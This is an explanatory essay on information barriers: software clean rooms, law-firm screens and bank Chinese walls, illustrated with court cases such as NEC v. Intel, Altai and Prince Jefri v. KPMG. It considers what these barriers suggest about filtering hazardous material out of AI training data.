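# Information barriers and clean rooms as evidence on whether knowledge can be walled off

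## What is an information barrier, and what counts as a failure?

An information barrier is a set of rules, separations and records that an institution uses to keep specified information from specified people or systems. Software companies build them when they want to match what a rival's product does without copying it. Law firms put them around a lawyer who used to act for the other side, banks put them between their dealers and their funds, and many publishers and studios refuse to read unsolicited submissions. Different trades use different names (ethical wall, screen, firewall, Chinese wall, clean room), but the idea is much the same. Some developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now attempt something similar by removing hazardous material from the text their systems learn from. How much to expect of this depends partly on how well people have walled off knowledge elsewhere, and on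 whether anyone could tell afterwards if the barrier had worked.

Wine, a free program that runs Windows software on Linux and other systems, is a convenient small case. Its volunteers have to write functions that behave as Microsoft's do, often where Microsoft has not documented the behaviour, without infringing Microsoft's copyright. Under Wine's *Clean Room Guidelines*, a contributor who wants to know what a Windows function does writes a test program and observes the results. Contributors may not disassemble Microsoft's code. They also may not read its source, even when Microsoft has made it public, unless it is under a compatible open licence.

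In *USB Printing (for vinyl cutter) support & AI Assisted Code Contributions Policy*, a message to Wine's mailing list, Cascade described getting a vinyl cutter to work under Wine with extensive help from Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Cascade had not read any Windows source code, but added, "I can't prove that the model wasn't trained on it." Wine's guidelines now prohibit code that such models generate. Clean-room worries are one reason, but Alexandre Julliard, who leads the project, called them "not even the main issue", because Wine needs a proper authorship record and a compatible licence for everything it ships, and the legal status of a model's output is unsettled.

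### Prevention and proof

A barrier has to stop knowledge from passing and let somebody else establish later that none passed. These two functions diverge in Cascade's message. According to the Sedona Conference's *Commentary on the Use of Clean Rooms* (2025), a draft from an American legal research institute, the written protocol should make exposure "extremely unlikely if not impossible" and show this to a judge or jury who reads it later. Zeidman (2023), in *A Gold Standard for Clean Room Development*, describes the same aims in commercial terms, as a lower chance of a lawsuit and a better chance of surviving one. *Clean room coding in the age of AI*, from the law firm Reed Smith, treats the evidence as part of what a company pays for when it uses a clean room to copy a product's functions.

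A barrier can fail despite good records, or work without leaving any. The Sedona Conference concedes that a company can follow all its recommendations and still have an ineffective clean room, or depart from them and have an effective one.

### How the clean side ends up with the knowledge

Suppose a Wine developer's new function works internally exactly as Microsoft's does. A colleague may have emailed the developer a page of Microsoft's source after the project began. That would be a leak, which means protected information crossed the barrier after it was set up. Or the developer may have read the source years earlier in another job. That would be contamination, where a person or thing on the clean side already had the information before the barrier existed. The developer may also have worked out the method from tests and general skill, without a leak or contamination, which is called re-derivation.

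Projects differ in how strictly they guard against contamination. In *Legal issues for contribution code into Wine*, Julliard (2007) told a would-be contributor that promising not to copy or consult the Windows source would not be enough; anyone who had seen parts of that source could not write code for Wine. The GNU project, which set out to write a free replacement for Unix, is less strict. According to GNU's *Referring to Proprietary Programs*, a programmer with a vague recollection of a Unix program's internals may still write an imitation, but should try to organise it differently, for example by designing for speed where the original saved memory. This is meant to make the memory irrelevant, but it relies more on programmers knowing what they remember, which people do not always know. American copyright law has a theory of "subconscious copying" for such cases. The notes to *17.18 Copyright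 Infringement—Copying—Access Defined*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, link that theory to works so widely distributed that the defendant probably came across them somewhere.

Re-derivation is lawful. The U.S. Code (2021) excludes "reverse engineering, independent derivation" from the improper means of acquiring a trade secret, and copyright law likewise permits independent creation of a similar work. A court judging one of the older barriers therefore asks how someone got the knowledge. When the newest barriers are used to keep a hazardous method away from a system, what mostly matters is whether the system has the method, even if it worked it out unaided. Evidence that a clean room would survive a lawsuit is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

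The fourth kind of failure is a barrier that held but that nobody can show held. IPWatchdog's *Planning for Independent Development* (2023) describes the typical case: a company sees a partner's confidential design, the deal collapses, and the company later releases something similar. Formally the accuser must prove misuse, but in practice the company needs a convincing account of its own work, and the finished product may not provide one. The Ninth Circuit's *17.17 Copying—Access and Substantial Similarity* lists coincidence, independent creation and a prior common source as innocent explanations for similarity, and only a "striking" similarity rules them out. IPWatchdog points out that trade secret law also covers knowledge of a rival's failed experiments, so a team that uses this knowledge to skip them has used the secret even if its product looks nothing like the original.

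### Expression, facts, methods and ability

Whether a barrier held also depends on what it was meant to keep out. Copyright protects only expression. Under the Ninth Circuit's *17.4 Copyright—Subject Matter—Ideas and Expression (17 U.S.C. § 102(b))*, anyone may use procedures, methods of operation, discoveries, and facts such as the names and addresses in a telephone directory. Cohen (2026), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, gives the example of a cookbook, whose text and pictures may be under copyright although the way to cook the dish is not. A clean room for copyright purposes therefore deliberately lets ideas through in a specification and stops only the wording. Trade secret law can protect the method itself, so in a trade secret case the same specification might be the leak.

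Facts are harder to contain than wording because they appear in many places and survive paraphrase. Practical ability, the capacity to carry out a task, differs from both. An experienced cook may be able to make a dish without the recipe, while a beginner may ruin it even with the recipe at hand. So a person's or system's failure to recite a document is weak evidence about whether they know the method, and a quiz about the method only indirectly tests whether they can use it.

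Cohen gives a mathematical example of a barrier that limits what each answer reveals but not what many answers reveal together. An earlier proposal, near access-freeness, compares a model trained on a copyrighted work with a "safe" model trained without it. For any one prompt, the probability that the model produces something substantially similar to the work must be at most 2^*k* times the probability that the safe model does, where *k* is a small number. Cohen proved that a model can satisfy this condition, for arbitrarily small *k*, and still let a user reconstruct its entire training set word for word by combining its answers to many prompts.

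Cohen's replacement is useful beyond copyright because it defines failure relative to a baseline. The baseline is a clean-room world in which the developer removes a protected work, and everything that stems from it, from the training data before training the model. Copying means producing something too similar to a protected work. A training method is "(κ, β)-clean" if every user whose probability of copying in the clean-room world is at most β has a probability of at most κ in the real world. β is never zero, since even random typing has some chance of reproducing a protected text. It also allows for whatever the user brings from elsewhere. On this view, we should compare a barrier's results with what would have happened without the material, rather than require zero matches.

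### Why leak rates are hard to know

A leak rate is the number of leaks divided by the number of opportunities for one, so it cannot be calculated from a list of known leaks alone. If there were *N* opportunities, a share *p* of them ended in a leak, and a share *d* of those leaks came to light, the number of known leaks is *N* × *p* × *d*. Twelve known leaks in 1,000 projects would mean a true rate of 12 percent if one leak in ten comes to light, and 2 percent if six in ten do. Usually *d* is unknown, and often so is *N*, because few institutions count the projects in which nothing went wrong. The rate also depends on what counts as an opportunity, which could be a project, a working day or a single message between the two sides.

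The share of leaks that stay hidden can be large because both parties to a leak may prefer silence. Lee, Nathan and Wang (2024), in *China Walls*, note that when two arms of a bank share information, they do it privately and in "plausibly deniable" ways, and the whole conglomerate profits. Neither arm has a reason to sue the other. The leaks that do come to light are also unrepresentative, because they tend to involve an injured outsider who noticed a resemblance, had money for lawyers and did not settle quietly.

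Court cases are therefore the weakest evidence of how often barriers fail, although they are often the best evidence of how they fail, since litigation can compel people to produce emails and testimony about a particular failure. Surveys reach people who were never sued, and can supply the denominator for a failure rate. But respondents may not know about a leak, or may not want to admit it.

Statistical traces of hidden flows are better evidence than either. Lee and colleagues used data on nearly all foreign-exchange trades in Israeli shekels. They checked whether a bank's fund changed its trading volume, relative to an unrelated fund, around days when the bank's dealer made an exceptionally large trade. The data include the occasions when nothing happened, and the method doesn't depend on anyone admitting to a leak. They also tested the method on funds belonging to the same bank, which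 had no wall between them, and it detected heavy sharing. Without that check, a finding of no leaks might only mean that the method couldn't detect them. Even with it, such a finding sets an upper limit on the flow but can't show that it was zero, and it covers only information that would have moved trades.

Controlled experiments are the best evidence for estimating how often barriers fail, because the experimenter knows what is behind the barrier and counts every trial. They are hard to arrange inside a law firm or a bank, but more practical with AI, because a developer can train two models that differ only in whether the training text contained the material. Their main weakness is that results from a small, tidy experiment may not apply to a large commercial system.

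### The same terms for language models

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. What it has learned is spread across a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine its behaviour, so a developer can't look up whether a given document is in them. Most of this learning happens in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, when the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of data, for example to make the model follow instructions. It also changes the weights, so it can add knowledge that pretraining left out. The context window holds the text the model can use while it answers, including the user's question and any documents that the user or a search tool supplies. This text can affect the answer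 without changing the weights. Data filtering is the removal of selected documents or passages from the training text before training starts.

Filtering is the closest thing in AI to a clean room, and the terms above apply to it. A hazardous document that gets past the filter is a leak, as is one that comes in later through fine-tuning or the context window. A model is contaminated from the start if its developer builds on weights that someone else pretrained on unfiltered text. Re-derivation would mean that the model works out the missing knowledge from the ordinary science that the filter left in place.

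A lawyer behind an information barrier may have colleagues who know the secret, and the barrier relies on their duty not to pass it on. The Law Society of New South Wales' *Information Barrier Guidelines* start from that duty, which a law practice owes to its former clients. A model owes no duty of confidence to anyone, so this part of the comparison does not carry over. Developers can train a model to decline certain questions, but no professional body enforces the refusal, and the knowledge is still in the weights.

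In other ways, the developer is in a better position than the law firm. People cannot unlearn things on request, and IPWatchdog's *Preventing an IP Infection* (2023) warns that a company may have to start over with new engineers after serious contamination. An AI developer can discard the weights and train again on corrected text. The developer has to pay the full cost of pretraining again, but nothing carries over from the old weights.

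A model's developer can in principle list and search every file in its training text, whereas no engineer could list everything she has ever read. The list alone is not enough to establish what the model had access to. In Cohen's clean-room world, the developer must remove the protected work and every text that stems from it, and somebody must first recognise those texts. Outsiders seldom have the list. The Sedona Conference accepts that AI tools may help in a clean room, on the assumption that nobody trained them on the protected information, but Cascade had no means of checking that assumption.

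## How does a clean room work, and how do clean rooms get contaminated?

A clean room divides a project between people who may study the original product and people who may not. The first group describes what the product does, and the second builds a new one from the description. Phoenix Technologies used this method in 1983 and early 1984 to make a substitute for the IBM PC's BIOS, the built-in program that starts the computer and gives other software access to its disk, screen and keyboard. Rival manufacturers needed a compatible BIOS for their machines to run the same operating system and applications as IBM's. Phoenix could easily find out how the BIOS worked because IBM had printed the source code in its technical reference manuals, but it was harder to show that the new program was not a copy.

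According to *Phoenix Technologies Produces the First Commercially Available IBM PC Compatible ROM Bios*, a timeline entry that relies on a Wikipedia article, engineers who had read IBM's listings wrote specifications for the BIOS's interfaces. A second group of engineers, who had not read the listings, used these specifications to write the code from scratch. According to the entry, the second group therefore could not have copied IBM's code, however closely the two programs matched. This is true only if the specifications contained none of IBM's code and the second group had never seen it. Most procedures in a modern clean room are meant to ensure and document those two conditions.

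### Writing the specification

The Sedona Conference describes a fuller version of the procedure, designed for trade secret disputes. A manager, often a lawyer, first identifies the information that has to be kept out and who in the company has already seen it. The written protocol has to describe this information well enough for people to recognise it, without disclosing it. One sample description bars the company from using "certain chemical combinations" that a named competitor developed to make jet fuel burn better. An engineer who reads this knows which subject to be careful about but learns nothing about the chemistry. The engineer therefore can't tell whether a particular mixture is barred, so someone who knows the combinations has to check the work.

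A company may decide to keep more information out of the clean room than the law requires, for instance to preserve a business relationship. The Sedona Conference suggests that the company record that it is going beyond the legal requirement. Otherwise an opponent could later present the list of excluded information as an admission that everything on it was a secret.

The people who study the original are usually called the dirty team. The specification they write for the builders should describe what the new product must do, but not how the original does it. For example, a specification for a BIOS function that reads data from a disk could state where a calling program puts the number of the sector it wants, where the data will appear, and which error code comes back if the sector does not exist. It should not give the order of the steps inside IBM's routine or the names IBM's programmers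 chose. The line between what a product does and how it does it is not always clear. If popular programs depend on a side effect of the original routine, the new product must reproduce it, so the specification has to include it.

That may be enough for copyright purposes, but not in a trade secret case. In *Oakwood Laboratories v. Thanoo* (2021), cited by the Sedona Conference, a federal appeals court ruled that "use" of a trade secret includes using it to assist or accelerate research. A specification that steered the builders towards the approach that works could therefore count as misuse, even if it contained no technical detail. One safeguard in the Sedona Conference's commentary is to require the dirty team to link every requirement in the specification to public information or to know-how that the company had already documented. A later reader can check those links, but they cannot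 show why the team picked those requirements from everything in the public sources.

### The monitor, the builders and the log

A monitor reads the specification before the builders do. If the monitor finds protected information in it, the dirty team has to rewrite it and submit it again. The monitor can also handle the builders' questions. For example, a builder who wants to know what happens when a disk request fails writes to the monitor, who passes the question to the dirty team and reads the answer before sending it on. The Sedona Conference's sample protocol includes an option that allows only written communication between the two sides and lets the monitor edit it before passing it on.

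A good monitor is hard to find. An outsider can be independent, but may not know the technology well enough to notice that a harmless-looking sentence gives away a secret. An engineer or lawyer from inside the company is more likely to notice, but also more likely to have an interest in the product's success. American courts that have ordered clean rooms have chosen different kinds of monitor. The Sedona Conference mentions one court that appointed a magistrate judge, another that required an independent forensic examiner with expertise in source code, and a third that let a company employee do the job under the direction of a court-appointed special master.

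The builders, or clean team, should have had no exposure to the original. A company can give candidates a questionnaire about their earlier jobs. Experience with industry-standard technology helps because it makes it more believable that the team could have built the product independently. Having worked with the competitor's own technology is a reason to leave someone out. Some companies hire an entirely new team.

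Companies cannot always keep every exposed person off the project. An executive may have seen a rival's confidential plans during merger talks and still have to approve the finished product, or one engineer may have a skill that nobody else has. For such cases, the Sedona Conference suggests, among other measures, limiting the person to giving high-level guidance or to accepting or rejecting the end result. Even this lets some information through. If an executive who knows the rival's design rejects four versions and accepts the fifth, the team learns something from the rejections, even if the executive didn't intend it.

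The builders keep a log of the documents they received, the articles they relied on and any products they took apart, with receipts to show how they obtained them. The dirty team logs what it sent across, to whom and when. Some clean rooms are locked rooms with keycard entry and a rule against following a colleague through the door. Others are separate folders with a list of who may open them. Participants sign an undertaking at the start. When the project ends, or if they resign before then, the company may ask them to attest that they used nothing protected.

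These records protect the company only if other people can examine them, but conversations between lawyers and their clients are normally confidential. In *Computer Associates v. Quest Software* (2004), a federal court in Illinois held that an opponent may obtain a lawyer's communications with people in a clean room if it needs them to judge whether the clean room worked. The Sedona Conference therefore suggests using one lawyer to run the barrier and another to give advice the company wants to keep confidential.

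The response to a breach depends on how far the information has spread. The company may remove one person, quarantine some documents and rewrite the affected part of the product, or it may have to start again with a new team. The Sedona Conference's aim is that violations "would almost certainly be noticed and recorded". That is plausible for an email that passes through the monitor, but much less so for a remark over lunch or something a builder read years ago, and the people involved may not realise they have anything to report.

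IBM and Fujitsu used a much larger clean room. Fujitsu sold mainframe computers that could run software written for IBM's, and IBM accused it of copying the operating system. In 1987 two arbitrators, Robert Mnookin and John Jones, ordered the companies to use a secured facility where Fujitsu's programmers could examine IBM's programming material for a fee. The programmers could bring out only the information needed for compatibility, written on survey sheets, and an independent supervisor checked the sheets before Fujitsu's developers saw them. This addresses the worry about a biased monitor, since the supervisor did not work for Fujitsu, but it is still difficult to decide which facts about a program belong to its interface.

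### NEC's second version as a control

Even with good records, the new product may still look suspiciously like the old one. Builders usually answer that anyone doing the same job would have written much the same thing. Somebody tested this claim in the dispute between Intel and the Japanese company NEC.

In March 1984, NEC launched two processors, the V20 and V30, that ran the same programs as Intel's 8088 and 8086, but faster. Both companies' chips contained microcode, a low-level program that breaks each instruction into the steps the circuits carry out. After Intel began warning NEC's potential customers that NEC's chips infringed Intel's copyright, NEC asked a federal court in California to declare that the chips did not infringe, and Intel countersued.

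Hiroaki Kaneko, an engineer who helped write NEC's new microcode, had earlier extracted and studied Intel's, according to *Intel vs NEC* (Babbage, 2023). The two programs differed in many ways. For example, NEC's microinstructions were 29 bits long and Intel's were 21. But they dealt with a hardware fault the same way and handled certain errors similarly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intel vs. NEC*, Intel also pointed to how unusually fast NEC had worked and how little its developers had documented. NEC replied that the hardware had made the similarities necessary. The two chip families did share some hardware, although the findings in *NEC Corp. v. Intel Corp* (U.S. District Court, N.D. Cal., 1986) also mention hardware in NEC's chips that Intel's lacked.

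NEC had to support this defence with evidence. In *NEC Corp. v. Intel Corp*, the judgment that eventually decided the case, Gray (1989) reasoned that the Copyright Office cannot know what constraints a programmer worked under, so an accused company that relies on such constraints has to show them.

In August 1986, after the first round of the trial, NEC's lawyers feared they would lose and arranged for replacement microcode. One engineer studied Intel's chips and wrote a specification of how they worked. Gary Davidian, a microcode specialist who had never seen Intel's version, wrote the new microcode at his home in Mountain View. He had specifications for the V20 and V30, a program that imitated the chip, and a set of tests his code had to pass. He also regularly sent questions to NEC in Tokyo. NEC gave him six months and promised a bonus for each day he finished early. He finished in 15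 days, apart from some later adjustments for the real hardware.

NEC had wanted a spare product in case a court banned its original one. Instead, Davidian's work became evidence, because his microcode also resembled Intel's. If an engineer who has never seen the original code writes the same sequence for the same task, finding that sequence in the accused program is weak evidence of copying. The weight of a shared feature depends on how probable the feature is if the programmer copied, divided by how probable it is if the programmer worked independently. Lawyers and experts usually have to guess the second probability, but Davidian's microcode gave them some evidence of it.

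The judge accepted the comparison and, according to Babbage, called the new microcode "compelling evidence". At the end of the hearings, Tech Monitor reported that NEC considered the new microcode very close to Intel's, while Intel saw significant differences. In February 1989 the court ruled that microcode could be copyrighted but that Intel had not proved that NEC infringed its copyright. According to Tech Monitor, the judge also held that Intel had forfeited its copyright by letting other manufacturers distribute chips without a copyright notice.

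Davidian's clean-room version showed that a programmer could arrive at the features NEC's code shared with Intel's without seeing Intel's code. It could not establish how Kaneko, who had seen Intel's code, came by the same features. The entry for the Computer History Museum's *Davidian, Gary oral history, part 1 of 2* (2019) therefore goes too far in claiming that the clean-room version proved NEC had not copied.

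The comparison also has weaknesses as an experiment. Davidian was the only participant, and another engineer might have reproduced features that he did not. His instructions also came from NEC, which knew Intel's code well. If one of Intel's coding habits had entered NEC's specification or an answer from Tokyo, it would have appeared in Davidian's code and looked like a hardware constraint. A stricter version would have used several engineers and a specification written by someone with no stake in the result.

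Davidian's speed also undermines Intel's argument that quick work was a sign of copying, because he did the job in 15 days without access to the original. He started with a finished specification and a complete set of tests, though, so his time is not directly comparable with that of NEC's own engineers.

NEC's lawyers in effect created a small part of Cohen's clean-room world and examined the result. Few companies do this, probably because it means paying for the same product twice.

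### How protected material got in

*Computer Associates International, Inc. v. Altai, Inc.* (Walker, 1992), an appeals court opinion, describes how one employee used his former employer's code in a new program. Altai sold a program called ZEKE, which scheduled jobs on IBM mainframes, and wanted a version for a second operating system. James Williams of Altai recruited Claude Arney, a friend he trusted, who worked for Computer Associates and knew its ADAPTER program well. When Arney left in January 1984, he took copies of the ADAPTER source code with him, in breach of his employment agreements. Over the next four months he wrote two versions of a component called OSCAR, and about 30 percent of its code came from ADAPTER.

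Nobody else at Altai knew about the copying. Altai used OSCAR 3.4, the version containing the copied code, in its products from 1985 until August 1988. Computer Associates first learned of possible copying in late July 1988, and Altai itself apparently found out when the legal papers arrived and Williams asked Arney whether the accusation was true.

Williams then asked Arney which sections he had copied from ADAPTER, but did not look at the ADAPTER code himself. Altai locked away Arney's copy of that code and excluded him from the project. Eight programmers who had not worked on OSCAR 3.4 replaced the copied parts, working from a description of the operating system services that ZEKE needed. They took about six months and finished in November 1989. Altai paid $364,444 for infringement in the earlier version, and the courts found that the new one, OSCAR 3.5, did not infringe.

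The courts cleared Altai's new version without ruling that the barrier had held. They assumed for the analysis that Altai had access to ADAPTER while writing it, and found that the two programs were not similar enough in the parts that copyright protects. By the same reasoning, they would have cleared a company that kept no records, provided its program was equally different. People often cite the case as a victory for clean rooms, and the procedure probably did give Altai a better program to defend.

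The rewrite also kept the idea of putting a separate component between ZEKE and the operating system. Arney had persuaded Williams to do this without telling him that the idea came from ADAPTER. The eight programmers replaced the component's code but did not reconsider whether ZEKE should have such a component, and their brief was to keep as much of OSCAR 3.4 as they legitimately could. Copyright law permitted this, though the barrier went up five years too late to protect the idea.

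In *Oracle v. Google*, the original code again came in with the person who had written it. Google said that it had built Android's versions of the Java programming libraries in a clean room. Joshua Bloch had written a nine-line function called rangeCheck, which checks that a requested stretch of a list lies within the list, while he worked at Sun Microsystems, the company that created Java and that Oracle later bought. He moved to Google and put the same nine lines into sorting code that he contributed to Android. In 2012 the jury found that the copying infringed, although the trial judge described it as innocent.

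Android's source code also included eight test files that someone had made by decompiling Java code, which means turning the finished program back into something close to its source. The judge ruled that these infringed as well, though no phone ever carried them. Bloch's function is a case of contamination, since he knew the code before he joined the project, and the decompiled files are a leak. Oracle could find both because Google publishes Android's source, so anyone can compare it with Java's. Copying by a company that keeps its code private would have been much harder to detect. The larger part of the lawsuit concerned the declarations that programmers use to call the Java libraries, which Google had copied openly, not through a failed barrier. The Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that this copying was fair use.

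Atari Games took a more deliberate route when it wanted to sell cartridges for Nintendo's game console, which would not run any cartridge that lacked a program called 10NES. Atari's engineers tried to read the program from the chips but could not recover enough of it. In 1988 Atari's lawyers obtained the source code from the US Copyright Office by falsely stating that the company needed it to defend itself in an infringement suit. Its engineers then wrote a program called Rabbit that unlocked the console.

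Rabbit was written in a different programming language from 10NES and ran on a different chip, so simply comparing their text would have shown little. But Rabbit contained equivalents of 10NES instructions that did nothing to unlock the console. Atari explained that Nintendo might one day change its consoles in a way that made them necessary. In *Atari Games v. Nintendo* (1992), the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit was not persuaded and upheld a preliminary injunction. Functionless remnants like these are good evidence of copying for the same reason that Davidian's microcode was good evidence against it. Two programmers with the same task will often choose the same useful steps because those steps help complete it, but the task gives them no reason to include the same useless ones.

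Intel made this type of argument about "similar errors" in NEC's microcode. Its argument was weaker because the fault was in the hardware of both companies' chips, so each program had to deal with it. A step may also look pointless only because the examiner has not understood its purpose.

Remnants turn up when someone has worked closely from the original text, and a careful programmer can remove them. They are unlikely when only an idea has entered the clean room, such as Arney's suggestion of a separate component or the knowledge that a certain approach will fail. The absence of remnants is therefore weak evidence that a clean room kept out methods or ideas.

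A redesign can fail even when the company has been warned and is trying to separate itself from its past. The Sedona Conference cites *UPI Semiconductor v. International Trade Commission* (2014), in which a chip company tried to insulate its new products from earlier misconduct by hiring outside design firms to draw new layouts and schematics. The Federal Circuit refused to treat this as a clean room because there was evidence of contamination. Zeidman lists such redesigns among the standard uses of a clean room, for companies that a court has already found to have misappropriated something. They start under worse conditions than a project like Phoenix's because the protected material may already be in old drawings, test results, and the memory of the engineers who know the product best.

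In January 2006, a developer of ReactOS, a free operating system intended to run Windows programs, alleged that a piece of its low-level code was identical to what he saw when he disassembled Windows XP. The code's author replied that he had studied the Windows version but had written his own, and that there was only one way to write it. NEC had made the same defence, but it had clean-room code to compare with its own, and ReactOS did not. The project closed public access to its code while it considered the allegation, and began an audit of the whole system. It also tightened its rules so that whoever disassembles a Windows component can't also write its replacement.

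Unlike a lawsuit, an audit like this covers files that nobody had complained about, so it can measure the share of examined files that are suspicious. But it counts resemblance and doubtful origin, so it would include similar code that two people wrote independently and miss ideas that had crossed the barrier without leaving similar text.

### Does the law require a clean room?

In 1992, a court briefly seemed to expect a clean room. Accolade made games for Sega's Genesis console, and its engineers had disassembled Sega's games to learn how cartridges work with the console. A federal judge in California held that the copies they made in the process infringed Sega's copyright, regardless of what the finished games looked like, and remarked that Accolade could have "programmed in a 'clean room'".

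Koball objected at the time, in *Sega Decision Challenge*, that this would not have solved the problem. In the classic method, the first team usually disassembles the original to write the specification, and so makes the same kind of copies. A team can sometimes avoid this by feeding inputs to the product and observing the outputs, as Wine's contributors do, but Koball argued that for some products no reasonable amount of such testing would produce an adequate description. A clean room keeps the copies away from the builders, but someone in the company generally still has to make them.

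The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit reversed the decision later that year. It held that disassembly is fair use when it is the only way to get at the unprotected, functional parts of a program and the company has a legitimate reason to want them. In *Sony v. Connectix* (2000), the same court allowed Connectix to copy the PlayStation's BIOS repeatedly while it developed software to run PlayStation games on a computer. Neither Accolade nor Connectix lost its case for lack of a clean room.

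Trade secret law does not generally require a clean room either, according to the Sedona Conference. A company may prove independent development by other means, but not having a clean room can still hurt its case. In *Adacel v. Adsync Technologies* (2020), a federal court in Florida let the plaintiff's expert point out that the defendant had not used a clean room, an accepted way of ensuring that it used no trade secrets. A company that does build one will have to show that its employees followed the rules.

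A company can also win a lawsuit even if its clean room was imperfect. In *Nordstrom Consulting v. M & S Technologies* (2008), the plaintiff complained that people who knew its source code might have contaminated the clean room. The court answered that even if the plaintiff could prove access (in copyright law, a reasonable opportunity to have seen the earlier work), it would still have to prove that the new software was substantially similar. So a company's win in court is not reliable evidence that its clean room kept out all knowledge of the earlier code.

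### What the cases say about frequency

Nobody knows how many clean rooms there have been. In the summer of 1992, *AMD Loses 287 Microcode Case* (Slater, 1992) mentioned that Intel's competitor AMD was developing clean-room microcode for its next processor, and that two smaller firms, Cyrix and C&T, had already sold fully compatible chips with clean-room microcode. These projects are on record because a trade newsletter was covering a lawsuit over a different matter, AMD's right to use Intel's microcode under an old licence. A clean room set up quietly after a failed merger might be recorded only in the company's own files.

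The number of failures is just as uncertain, and some famous examples should not be counted. Altai had no clean room when Arney copied ADAPTER. Atari's lawyers deliberately obtained the source code, which is different from a barrier failing. Android and UPI are the only cases above in which a company claimed to have kept the original out and a court found that protected material had got in. A failure rate calculated from the clean rooms in this section would mainly reflect which disputes became well known.

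The cases are more informative about how the material got in. It often came with a person who already knew it, as with Arney and Bloch, and none of the cases here involves a specification that carried the original's code past a monitor. This is a reason to spend more effort on choosing the builders than on monitoring what they receive, but not a strong one, because this kind of contamination is easier to detect. An employee who moves to a competitor attracts the old employer's suspicion, and copied code can be compared with its source. A specification that reveals slightly too much would produce a product that works well and has no suspicious lines of code. The plaintiff would see only that the competitor had solved the problem rather quickly, as Davidian also did.

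Altai gives some idea of how long a failure can stay hidden. The company shipped a component to customers for over three years while nearly a third of its code was copied, and the one person who knew had no reason to mention it. Smaller amounts of copied code, or copied methods, would presumably go unnoticed for longer.

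## Do the screens in law firms and prosecutors' offices hold?

A company that sets up a clean room can usually keep exposed engineers off the team, but a law firm that hires a lawyer from the other side of a case wants to keep both the lawyer and the case. Suppose a lawyer spends two years defending a manufacturer against a rival's lawsuit and learns which witnesses worry the manufacturer and how much it would pay to settle. She then joins the rival's law firm. She still owes the manufacturer confidentiality, and she may not work against it in the same case without its consent. But her new colleagues are already working against it and have a strong incentive to learn what she knows.

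American ethics rules traditionally treated every lawyer in a firm as knowing what any one of them knew, a rule called imputation. If a newly hired lawyer could not take a case against her former client, neither could anyone else at the firm. This protects former clients well, but the opposing party may lose its lawyers through no fault of its own, and experienced lawyers become harder to hire. A screen is a compromise in which the firm keeps the case and isolates the new lawyer from it.

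### What a screen requires

Under the American Bar Association's *Rule 1.10* (2023), part of a model code that each state may adopt, amend or ignore, a firm can screen a lawyer who has a conflict without the former client's consent, but it must exclude her from the matter in good time. Minkoff, Lockhart and Syracuse (2025), in *Attorney Professional Forum*, a column on New York's ethics rules, explain that this means as soon as reasonably possible after the firm discovers the conflict. A screen does not protect information the lawyer shared before it was in place.

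The screened lawyer may not receive any part of the fee from the case. This reduces her incentive to help but does not remove it, because the official comment on the rule lets her keep an ordinary salary or partnership share, and a firm that wins a big case has more money to distribute.

The firm must also promptly send the former client a written notice that describes the screen, and agree to answer questions and objections. If the former client asks in writing, the screened lawyer and a partner must certify compliance at reasonable intervals. They must certify it again when the screen ends. When the American Bar Association (ABA) adopted the rule in 2009, 24 states already allowed some form of screening, and according to the ABA Journal's *Follow the Middle Road*, 21 of them did not require certification. The people who sign the certificates are the ones who would have leaked the information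 or benefited from it. Signing makes lying riskier, but it does not reveal a leak that the signer never noticed.

States disagree about whom a firm may screen. The model rule allows a screen even for a lawyer who ran the case for the other side. New York did not allow screens for most lawyers who change firms until January 2025, and its new rule excludes anyone who substantially participated in managing the litigation or had continuing authority over its major decisions. California also refuses a screen to a lawyer who substantially participated in the earlier matter, according to the Bar Association of San Francisco. In an example from Minkoff and colleagues, an associate who took a few depositions could probably move to the opposing firm behind a screen, but the partner who led the case could not. This distinction makes sense if screens leak a little, because someone who knows the whole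 strategy can do serious damage with one remark, while an associate who did legal research may have nothing worth repeating.

### A barrier inside one department

English courts ask more directly whether the barrier will work. The leading case involved accountants who had done much the same work as lawyers. Between 1996 and 1998, KPMG helped Prince Jefri of Brunei with a large lawsuit and learned what he owned, where it was and which companies held it for him. Within about two months of finishing, it agreed to help the Brunei Investment Agency, which the prince had chaired, trace money that had left the agency's funds. Some of that money might have gone to him.

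*Prince Jefri Bolkiah v. K.P.M.G (A Firm)* (Browne-Wilkinson, Hope and colleagues, 1998) records that KPMG took considerable care over the barrier. Its London staff on the new project worked in a restricted room in a separate building, with separate file servers. KPMG's solicitors held the paper records of the old project, and KPMG deleted the electronic ones from its servers. The solicitors also interviewed everyone on the new team, and all swore that they had no confidential information about the prince. But 168 people had worked on his affairs, and the solicitors could not trace 23 former employees. Of the roughly 50 people on the new project, 11 had done some earlier work for him, though KPMG maintained that none of them knew anything confidential.

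The House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, ordered KPMG to stop, although nobody had shown that anything had leaked. According to CMS Law-Now's *House of Lords rule on the inadequacy of Chinese Walls* (1999), Lord Millett, who gave the main speech, objected that KPMG's arrangements were "established ad hoc and were erected within a single department". People also rotated between KPMG's projects, so more people were involved over time than on any one day. Lord Millett contrasted KPMG's arrangements with the standing barriers between separate departments that good practice requires in financial services. There is some measured evidence on whether those barriers work better.

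Under the ruling, once a former client shows that the firm holds relevant confidential information and is acting for an opponent, the firm must prove that there is no real risk of disclosure. A Canadian court had earlier asked for convincing evidence that a firm had taken "all reasonable measures". Lord Millett adopted this test but replaced "all reasonable" with "effective", so a firm that has done everything reasonable can still lose. Lord Hope favoured early intervention because, after a leak, it may be very hard to prove how the information got out, who received it and what they did with it.

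A few months later, Laddie (1999), in *Young and Irby v. Rhodes and Attwood*, had to decide how broadly this applied. The accountants Robson Rhodes were helping several hundred investors in the Lloyd's insurance market sue another firm, Pannell Kerr Forster, when the two firms announced plans to merge. Only about half a dozen people at Robson Rhodes knew the investors' secrets. One of the investors argued that, once those people worked alongside Pannell Kerr Forster's staff, "even an innocent answer, or a silence" could give something away.

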